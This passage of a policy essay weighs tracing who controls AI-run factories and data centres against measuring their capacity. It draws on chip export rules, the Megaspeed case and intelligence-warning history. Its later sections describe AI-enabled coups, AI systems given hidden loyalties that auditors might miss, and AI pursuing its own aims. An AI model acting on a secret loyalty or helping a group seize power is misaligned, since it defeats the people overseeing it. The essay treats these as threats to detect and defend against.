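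A single answer about who directs a plant would not be enough, because a software update can change that overnight. The Dutch minister suspended his order, but Nexperia must still tell him when it moves production equipment or knowledge between its sites, as Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* notes. A similar continuing duty could cover changes to an AI system's authority and to the list of people who can edit its instructions.

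Under a separate American programme, the Commerce Department can ban software and other technology from suppliers under the direction of a foreign adversary, even if nobody has bought an American business. It used this power in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. But the rule depends on a foreign supplier, so it would not apply to an American AI model in an American factory.

### The case against wider rules

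The obvious objection to a reporting requirement is that it would produce too many notifications. If even 10,000 British firms had to report that an AI system was making their purchasing decisions, the screening office would get about eleven times as many notifications as in the year to March 2024. Nearly all of them would be harmless, and reviewing them would leave officials less time for the few that mattered. Small manufacturers would also pay lawyers to find out whether a scheduling program counts as control.

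Wider rules would also give governments more power over companies that have done nothing wrong. Ralls spent almost two years in court to win the right to see unclassified evidence. A domestic owner would presumably have at least as strong a claim to a hearing, since it already owns its factory outright. Hearings would protect against abuse, but they would also slow down a government that thought it had found a danger.

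The Nexperia case shows that an intervention can cause harm even when the government knows exactly whom it is worried about. Karremans wanted to keep chips available, but his intervention first caused a shortage. A Volt party member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, agreed in a debate that action was needed but compared him to a driver who had floored the accelerator without updating the navigation. Karremans maintains that Europe would otherwise soon have lost Nexperia's wafer production altogether. Both could be right, because the shortage lasted weeks and the loss of the factories might have been permanent.

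A narrower duty would avoid much of the cost. It could apply only to plants that a country could not quickly replace, and require owners to disclose only who can overrule the AI system and who can change its instructions. Most of those plants already deal with a regulator, which could add these questions to its existing forms. An owner who wanted to hide the system's role would lie, as the engineer's nominees would. The rule would then help only if an employee or supplier told the authorities, who could act on the false statement without first proving that the plant was dangerous.

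## Chip export controls and the fifty per cent ownership rule

Nexperia's machines are useful only to people who can get into the building, whereas the chips in a data centre can work for a customer on another continent, and the operator can switch them to a different customer within minutes. An AI-run firm uses those chips to do the work of managers and office staff. Suppose the AI manager of one motor factory needs eight advanced chips. A data centre with 80,000 chips could then run 10,000 factories or train a new AI model, and the two uses would look much the same from outside.

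This is why data centres count as productive capacity, and why the United States restricts who may buy the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses the bureau wants to prevent.

### Why sellers must know who is behind a buyer

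An exporter needs a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The same order from a Singapore company may therefore be legal or illegal depending on who owns the company.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them and often can't get one. Until September 2025, the restrictions did not cover a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. A listed company could set up a new firm for a few thousand dollars and buy through it until BIS found and listed it.

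### How the Affiliates Rule counts ownership

BIS tried to end this with the Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) and in force from 29 September 2025. It applies the restrictions automatically to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly.

The rule adds together the stakes held by listed parties. If one listed party owns 30 per cent of a chip buyer and another owns 20 per cent, the buyer is covered, even if the two owners have had no contact with each other. If the owners face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply.

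The rule also applies through chains of companies. Suppose a listed party owns 60 per cent of company M, which owns 50 per cent of company N. M is covered because the listed party owns more than half of it, and N is covered because M owns half of it. The listed party's indirect share of N is only 30 per cent (0.6 × 0.5), but the rule does not multiply the stakes. If a listed party owns 50 per cent of the first company in a chain of five, and each company owns 50 per cent of the next, all five are covered, although the listed party's indirect share of the last is about 3 per cent.

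The automatic rule does not cover M if a listed party owns 49 per cent of it and can appoint most of its board. The test is ownership, not control, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. The broader American definition used to screen foreign investment would treat this as control. BIS calls a large minority stake or shared directors a "red flag", so the exporter must investigate further. BIS can also list M by name.

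BIS chose 50 per cent because exporters already use that figure for Treasury sanctions, and it invited comments on whether to lower it. A listed company that owns exactly half of a subsidiary could escape the automatic rule by selling 1 per cent to a nominee. An exporter who knows that a listed party holds shares but doesn't know how many must find out, get a licence or find an exemption that applies. Exporters can be liable even if the buyer deceived them, so they have a strong reason to check ownership carefully, but many countries' ownership registers won't help them much.

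The rule leaves out companies formed in the United States, whoever owns them. It would cover an AI-run subsidiary formed elsewhere, like any other, if listed parties held at least half its shares.

### Trading the rule for minerals

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States agreed to suspend it at a summit in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and China agreed to suspend its restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of many electric motors. The suspension began on 10 November 2025 and was to last a year. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the trade truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule has not changed, so it will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

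Later in November, China extended its suspension of separate curbs on gallium and other materials until 27 January, according to UA.News' *China extends US export restriction suspension until January 27* (2026). Both governments therefore have something to bargain with in January.

China's willingness to give something up suggests that it expected the rule to hurt. The rule covered Nexperia, for example, because its owner, Wingtech, was on the list. BIS had justified the rule by the risk that listed companies would buy through unlisted ones, and the truce did not reduce that risk. It also gave listed companies a deadline for finishing such purchases.

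The exchange may still have been worth it. A shortage of rare earths could have stopped factories within weeks, as the shortage of Nexperia's chips did, and BIS kept the power to list subsidiaries one at a time. But it added no new names between October 2025 and late November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

It is unclear whether exporters must still find out who owns a buyer while the restrictions are suspended. Washington could have kept that duty in force so that exporters would go on collecting the information. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says exporters must still resolve doubts about a listed party's stake, but the suspension covers the part of the regulations where that duty appears.

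### Megaspeed

In November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore business that rents out computing power. UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國* summarises a *New York Times* investigation, which reported that Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. It then bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips within roughly a year. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 50,000 chips. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Chinese companies could have used them remotely.

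Nvidia replied that it had found no Chinese shareholders in Megaspeed and no evidence that anyone had smuggled the chips to China. Megaspeed said it fully complied with American export controls. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* names Swiftdata as Megaspeed's owner, but it remains unclear who owns Swiftdata and whether 7Road kept any influence. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was still Chinese, the sales needed a licence under rules that already existed. If it wasn't, the Affiliates Rule would have stopped the sales only if listed parties had owned at least half of Megaspeed.

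In the clearest official statement about control, Singapore's government described Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, as one of the company's "key controllers", according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. Police did not find enough evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. UDN reports that company documents first named her as managing director and later dropped the title. Some American officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies and Reuters could not verify.

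The evidence about the chips' location is also inconclusive. In September 2024, American officials visited a data centre run by Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, and found some chips still in their boxes. They suspected the chips might be going to China but had no proof. According to a headline carried by HeadTopics, Indonesian police found empty server racks when they raided a Megaspeed subsidiary. Boxed chips and empty racks could be signs of smuggling, but they would also be normal in an unfinished data centre.

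The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

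Megaspeed was listed over a "significant risk" of diversion, not a finding that it had diverted chips, according to the official notice as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a post on a little-known blog. As of a week earlier, the authorities had disclosed no criminal charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went much further, complaining on television that Nvidia had sold to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies". Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary Apex was also listed, called that listing a mistake and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips.

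BIS had to list Swiftdata, Megaspeed and Speedmatrix separately. If the Affiliates Rule had been in force, listing the parent would have automatically covered any foreign subsidiary it owned at least half of, including new ones.

Sources also disagree about how much the listing restricts. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that BIS left out a designation needed to cover chips made abroad, as nearly all of Nvidia's are. The Tom's Hardware article *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* responds that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

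### Tracing the chip instead of the buyer

A government that can't establish who owns a buyer can still check where the chips are. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the sales records. If the manufacturer has built a secret digital key into each chip, they can also check its location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the signed reply within five milliseconds of sending the number, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away and can't be in China.

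A slow reply proves less, because busy networks also cause delays. Someone who extracts the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. A chip in a box can't answer, so only a visit would have helped with Speedmatrix's unopened boxes.

A location check would be good evidence that chips had not been smuggled, but Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips as long as they could rent them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Even if Megaspeed had rented all its chips to Chinese companies, a location check would have correctly placed the chips in Malaysia and Indonesia.

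A rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The limit is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed estimate would be about 67 times the limit.

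Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Because the checks cover control as well as ownership, they should reveal when a Chinese company holds 49 per cent of a customer and appoints its board. An operator also needs permission if it later uses chips it already has to serve a restricted customer.

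The table compares what each kind of check would reveal about chips sold to a data centre in Malaysia.

| What happens to the chips | Check on the buyer's owners | Location check | Check on the data centre's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone smuggles them to China | May find nothing wrong | Replies stop or come from too far away | Finds customers missing or invented |
| A Chinese company rents them openly | Identifies the data centre's owners | Finds them in Malaysia | Identifies the Chinese company |
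| A Chinese company rents them through a front company | Identifies the data centre's owners | Finds them in Malaysia | May find only the front company |
| An American-owned firm rents them for the AI system that runs it | Identifies the data centre's owners | Finds them in Malaysia | Identifies the firm and its American owner |

Only the customer check covers who uses rented chips, and it depends on honest records. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres without reaching it. Training a large model across chips this scattered would be difficult, but separate copies of an AI system don't need to be near each other. At eight chips per factory, those 7,000 chips could run 875 factories.

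An American-owned firm run by an AI system would pass all three checks without giving false information. The data centre's operator knows which account uses which chips and who pays, but it may not be able to see what the software is doing. If the operator closed the account, the firm could start a copy of the AI system in another data centre. The location check would not detect this, because the original chips would not have moved.

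The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. Those figures would help officials estimate the country's computing power but would not identify who rents it.

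## Whether knowing who is in control gives better warning than knowing how much exists

Counting a data centre's chips and finding out who rents them both take inspectors, legal powers and time. A government that wants warning of danger therefore has to decide which to do first.

### The case for control

The argument for pursuing control first has four steps:

1. When AI makes an economy grow very fast, new plants go up everywhere, so a surge in output no longer makes a dangerous firm stand out.
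2. The same plant can be harmless or dangerous, depending on who directs it. A factory can make motors for washing machines under one director and for attack drones under another.
3. Hidden concentration of control, in which one person, group or AI system secretly directs many plants that look independent, remains much rarer than growth.
4. Finding hidden concentration therefore raises the probability of danger more than finding growth does.

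The first step needs growth far faster than today's. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how this might happen. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In the first of their three stages, AI systems direct human workers through phone cameras and sensors. They estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double the workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would raise physical output to 12 times today's level, which they round to about 10.

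In the second stage, robots build more robots. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, and Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that automated factories could at first double it in about a year. As robots became easier to make, the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the stock. If the growth rate doubled after every three, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months, giving 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. In the third stage, very small machines could double in number in days or weeks.

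In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview by Moorhouse (2026) for Forethought, the physicist Damon Binder also arrives at roughly annual doubling. He uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but does very little to show how likely it is. That is a fair criticism of both estimates, and the case for knowing who is in control depends on them.

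The third step may be the weakest. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI systems direct whole industries. If thousands of honest firms quietly let the same system make their decisions, hidden direction by a shared system could become as ordinary as growth. In Critch's production web, nobody is in overall control, so there would be no hidden controller to find.

### An old dispute about capabilities and intentions

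Intelligence officers have long argued over a similar question. Under a traditional military rule, they should estimate what an enemy can do, not what it intends to do. Cynthia Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, traces the rule to field commanders, who have to prepare for anything the opposing forces are capable of. Grabo, who specialised in warning for the US government for about 30 years, wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. She blames the near disaster in Korea in November 1950 on commanders who ignored the rule and kept advancing towards China because they presumed it did not intend to fight, although it had the troops to do so.

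But Grabo rejects the idea that analysts can measure capabilities and only guess at intentions. Before that Chinese offensive, most estimates of the troops in Manchuria were probably no more than half the true number. In the 1950s the United States considerably overestimated Soviet missile forces. During the Vietnam War, analysts had little doubt that North Vietnam meant to supply its troops through Laos, but they struggled to estimate how much got through.

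She wants analysts to infer intentions from capabilities. She writes that an extraordinary military buildup is "often the single most important and valid indication of intent", because states rarely pay for one without expecting to use it. The further the buildup departs from normal behaviour, the more likely an attack is.

Grabo's reasoning favours measuring capacity when the economy grows slowly, but much less so when it grows quickly. If ordinary firms double their plants every year with cheap robot labour, a hostile firm can do the same without standing out or spending much. As the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo explains, observers learn nothing about intentions from an action that requires no sacrifice, because a hostile actor could take it as readily as a friendly one. The same principle counts against relying on ownership forms, which are very easy to fill in falsely.

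Neither side in the old dispute had to ask who controlled the forces, because everyone knew that the troops in Manchuria took their orders from Beijing. An analyst who doesn't know who controls a factory has to find out, and then judge what the controller wants. The analyst can identify the right controller and still misjudge its aims. In AI 2027, for example, everyone knows which AI system runs the special economic zones, but that doesn't prevent people from misjudging what it wants.

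Evidence about control resembles what Grabo calls political indications. She points out in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that analysts can't count political developments as they count tanks, and that governments find political deception easier than military deception. Yet she considers political context crucial for judging an adversary's intentions. A secret change in who directs 40 factories would also be hard to quantify and easy to disguise, and it might matter more than anything a satellite could photograph.

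Evidence of who controls a firm also tends to be scattered. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter found that several American agencies held relevant intelligence before the Japanese attack in 1941. Some of it was lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance elsewhere, some was delayed by bureaucracy, and some was kept secret from the people who needed it. To find a hidden controller, an investigator would similarly have to combine invoices, bank payments and software access records, whereas a single satellite image can reveal a new plant.

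The foreword to Wohlstetter's book warns of "a poverty of expectations", meaning a routine obsession with dangers that may be familiar rather than likely. An agency used to looking for nominees might never ask which AI system approves a factory's orders.

### An illustrative calculation

Grabo suggests that warning analysts use Bayes' theorem, among other techniques, to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100,000 groups of plants, and one group in 1,000 is hostile, meaning that whoever directs it is preparing to do serious harm. There are then 100 hostile groups and 99,900 harmless ones.

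Suppose 100 of 100,000 groups are hostile, and output surges in 90 per cent of the hostile groups and 50 per cent of the harmless ones. Analysts who look for surges will find 90 hostile groups and 49,950 harmless ones. The probability that a surging group is hostile is therefore 90 divided by 50,040, or about 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for groups overall.

Suppose investigators find hidden common control in 50 per cent of the hostile groups and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. They would then have found 50 hostile groups and 999 harmless ones, so a group found to have a hidden controller has a 4.8 per cent chance of being hostile. If the hostile controllers hide so well that investigators find only 5 per cent of them, that chance falls to about 0.5 per cent.

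The table adds three variations. In the slow economy, only 2 per cent of harmless groups surge. In the row on shared AI managers, investigators find hidden common control in 20 per cent of harmless groups because so many honest firms have quietly adopted the same AI system. The last row combines both kinds of evidence in the fast economy.

| Evidence | Hostile groups showing it | Harmless groups showing it | Chance that such a group is hostile |
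|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in output, fast economy | 90 | 49,950 | 0.18% |
| Surge in output, slow economy | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Hidden common control | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| Hidden common control, well concealed | 5 | 999 | 0.5% |
| Hidden common control, shared AI managers | 50 | 19,980 | 0.25% |
| Surge and hidden common control | 45 | about 500 | 8.3% |

In the slow economy, a surge is almost as informative as the discovery of a hidden controller, so the case for tracking control depends on rapid growth. In the fast economy, concealment alone would make such a discovery less informative than a surge only if investigators found fewer than 1.8 per cent of hostile controllers. Shared AI managers weaken the case more, because they remove nearly all of the advantage of tracking control even when investigators still find half of the hostile controllers.

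The last row assumes that a surge is no more likely when there is a hidden controller, whether the group is hostile or harmless. In practice the two may go together, since an investor who secretly buys up factories will often expand them. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision analysis of Pearl Harbor, allows for signals that depend on one another in this way.

Capacity is better than control for ruling groups out. In the fast economy, a group whose output hasn't surged has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being hostile. If investigators look for a hidden controller and find none, the chance falls only to about 1 in 2,000, and if hostile controllers hide well, it barely falls. An agency could therefore set aside the half of the groups without a surge and investigate control only in the rest. This would halve its work but overlook 10 of the 100 hostile groups.

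Even at 4.8 per cent, the agency would face about 20 false alarms for every real threat. Someone who called every group harmless would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher, in service from 1903 to 1950, who denied the predictions of war that people brought him every year and was "only wrong twice".

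False alarms also make later warnings less credible. According to Betts, Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when the attack came. Because the chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, he could not persuade his colleagues in October that an attack was coming.

Whether a 4.8 per cent chance is enough to act on depends on how burdensome the action is. An action that would prevent the harm completely is worth taking if the harm is more than about 21 times as great as the burden of acting. Grabo thinks the United States would probably have dispersed its fleet if it had seen even a 10 per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor. She also finds that officials are most receptive to early, uncertain warnings when they can respond with a small step, such as a diplomatic approach. For a suspicious group of factories, the equivalent might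 be a request for documents.

### The case for capacity

Supporters of measuring capacity can accept this arithmetic and still argue that warning shouldn't depend on detecting hidden control. A hostile director can take more care to hide, but it still needs buildings, electricity and deliveries. Shadow fleet tankers, for example, remain visible from space even though their owners pay for anonymity.

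Physical signs can mislead too. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, output rises about tenfold largely because people work better, so much of the increase could happen inside existing buildings. An analyst who counted buildings would miss that increase, though electricity use and lorry traffic would presumably still rise.

Capacity also limits how much harm anyone can do and how soon. Suppose an attacker needs 100,000 drones and a country's plants can make 2,000 a day. Whoever takes over the plants, openly or secretly, will need 50 days to make enough drones, unless there are stocks to seize. The government can plan its defences around that limit without knowing who the attacker might be, and it could not work out the limit from a list of who controls the plants.

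If capacity doubled every year, however, the 50 days would fall to 25 after one year and about six after three. Once the plants could make 2 million drones a day, the attacker would need little more than an hour. A limit is useful only while capacity is scarce compared with what an attacker needs, and Davidson and Hadshar describe a world in which that might not last long.

Rapid growth also means that more capacity can be built during a slow investigation. Britain and the United States watched the Khan network for more than three years before they acted, partly by choice. In an economy that doubles every year, capacity grows eightfold in three years. Investigations can also end in a dispute over who controls a firm, as with Megaspeed, whose ownership was still unclear two years after the investigation began. Governments seldom have to argue about whether a plant exists, although they do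 argue about what it is for.

Control is not always hidden. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, a discussion between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in building industry quickly. If the danger is one country outgrowing the others, its rivals already know which government is in control, and they most need to know how fast its industry is growing.

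Knowing how much capacity exists tends to give early but vague warning. Grabo reports that American agencies dropped some very long-term preparations from their lists of warning signs. A programme to build many submarines, for example, might have little to do with an attack at any particular time.

### Seizing plants at the last moment

An attacker doesn't have to build or buy anything if it can take over what others have built. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, because the group would no longer need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, distinguishes three ways this could happen:

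- In a **military coup**, the plotters subvert armed forces that already exist. Investigators who look for new factories or changes of ownership will find neither.
- With **self-built hard power**, a private group develops its own AI-controlled forces. This would take factories and supplies, so both capacity measurement and the tracing of control could give warning.
- In **autocratisation**, elected leaders use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Everyone knows who they are, and they may need no new plants.

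An ownership search would therefore do little against the first and third routes. Measuring capacity would show how much the plotters could seize, though it would not reveal the plot either.

Intrusion could be faster still. Suppose that on Monday a hacker steals the password for the software that runs 200 motor factories, and on Tuesday changes what they make. An accurate check of ownership and control on Sunday would have found nothing wrong. Even with armies, evidence often doesn't get better as an attack approaches, because they may finish their most visible preparations long before they attack. In *Strategic Warning*, Grabo describes the opposite belief as widely held, and her other writing shows why it often fails. In the factory example, there would have been no visible preparations.

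Davidson and colleagues warn that someone could build an AI system with a secret loyalty to them, and that this could be hard to detect. If such a system ran the 200 factories, the person it served would have had the power to direct them from the day it was installed. The American screening rules count unused power as control, so under those rules that person would have controlled the factories before the coup. Investigators would have to examine the AI system to discover this control, because it would not appear in any ownership record.

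The last-moment objection is therefore a decisive reason not to rely on ownership records, but it only partly undermines the broader approach of identifying who is in control. It is strongest for intrusions from outside, where there is no earlier control to discover. Against these, governments may do better to limit what one intruder can reach. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If four providers each ran 50 of the 200 factories, one stolen password would give the hacker a quarter of them.

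### Watching scarce inputs or the AI systems themselves

A third view is that governments should spend less effort on both questions and watch a few things that every dangerous project would need. In Libya, for example, an inspector who knew that the advanced centrifuges' rotating parts were missing could have ruled out enrichment with those machines without counting the other parts or finding out who had ordered them. For AI-run firms, the obvious candidate is advanced chips, because only a few factories can make them.

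But scarce inputs may not stay scarce. Davidson and Hadshar argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people use materials more efficiently, find substitutes and improve mining. They also point to the human body as proof that capable machines could in principle be made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This long-run argument doesn't show that anyone could soon replace the most advanced chips. A count of chips also leaves out what they are used for, so, like other measures of capacity, it works best as a limit on the total.

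Watching the AI systems would address the question of aims more directly. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to check systems for secret loyalties. If a few systems ran most firms, auditors might examine those systems instead of tracing the owners of a million companies. The method would also work when the documents are true but the AI has aims of its own.

Auditors need access to an AI system to test it, and they may not get it if a firm runs a modified copy of a freely available model on rented chips. An obedient AI system could also pass every test while carrying out a criminal's instructions, so investigators would still have to find out who was giving the instructions.

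### Privacy and the power of the state

Any serious attempt to trace control would expose many innocent people. In the illustrative country, investigators would have to search the records of 99,900 harmless groups to find 50 hostile ones. Those records would show who owns what, who pays whom and who can give orders to which software. Thieves, blackmailers and business rivals could exploit them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against opening the EU's ownership registers to everyone, even though they held far less information.

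A register that only officials can search would reduce some of these risks but increase the state's power. This is a particular problem if the danger is a seizure of power, because Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* summary names heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt one. The register would show a leader planning a coup who could overrule the AI system in every factory. It would also help a government put pressure on companies that supported its opponents.

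Dividing the records among several agencies would make abuse harder, but it would recreate the problem Wohlstetter identified in the US government of 1941, when no one had all the information. A compromise would be to let agencies match their records only for a named group of firms, with a judge's permission. Investigators would then need grounds for suspicion before they started, which physical evidence could provide without anyone's bank records. Agencies would also collect much less information if the duty to disclose applied only to AI-run plants that are hard to replace.

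Measuring how much capacity exists intrudes less on individuals than tracing who controls it, though detailed electricity readings and delivery records can reveal a good deal about a small business. Privacy is a good reason for governments to start with physical evidence wherever that would be nearly as informative, but it doesn't show that knowing who is in control gives worse warning.

### Where the views part

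Much of the disagreement depends on how unusual a surge in output will be. Capacity will remain a useful warning sign if the number of robots keeps doubling about every six years and few harmless firms suddenly expand. But if automated factories across many industries begin to double their output every year, surges will become too common to be much use as a warning. Officials could watch for this change in ordinary production statistics, without waiting for an industrial explosion.

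A second disagreement is about how well hostile controllers can hide compared with harmless ones. Governments could run a test similar to the one Findley and colleagues ran on company providers. Officials would set up groups of firms with a secret common director, mix them with real groups and count how many the investigators found. They would also need to count how many honest groups the investigators flagged, because if many honest firms use the same AI managers, false alarms could make the method useless even if it caught most of the test cases. A high detection rate with few false alarms would favour tracing control. However, the test could overstate how well investigators would detect real offenders, because volunteers who know they will not go to prison might hide less carefully.

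People also disagree about whether attackers will build the productive capacity they need or seize it. The case for tracing control will be stronger if investigators keep finding private groups that have spent years acquiring plants through intermediaries. If the serious incidents instead involve stolen access to other people's plants, governments will benefit more from measuring how much capacity could be seized and securing the software that runs it.

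Researchers could test the case for examining AI systems in a laboratory by giving some models secret loyalties and asking auditors to identify which ones have them. If the auditors succeeded reliably, even when the loyalties appear only in rare situations, governments might need far less evidence from company records. If they failed, evidence from outside the models would remain essential.

The views also differ on what a warning should do. Nikki Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings fall on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. Police may be able to arrest attackers if officials know who they are but not how strong they are. Officials can still prepare defences when they know only how strong an attack could be.

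Evidence of who controls productive capacity, or of how much exists, doesn't help if leaders ignore it. Betts concludes that major warning failures result mainly from leaders' psychology rather than from analysts missing relevant data. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites research that found intelligence had given clear warnings of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but leaders did not widely recognise them because they were pursuing other policies.

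Evidence of capacity may persuade leaders more easily than evidence of control. Grabo believes that a realistic description of a military buildup often conveys the likelihood of an attack better than a series of judgements without the details behind them. Ministers can look at a photograph of a plant, but they have to trust an analyst's account of who secretly runs it. Studies of past warnings could check whether leaders act sooner on physical evidence. If they do, an agency that first learned of a danger by tracing payments might still need to photograph the plant before its government would respond.
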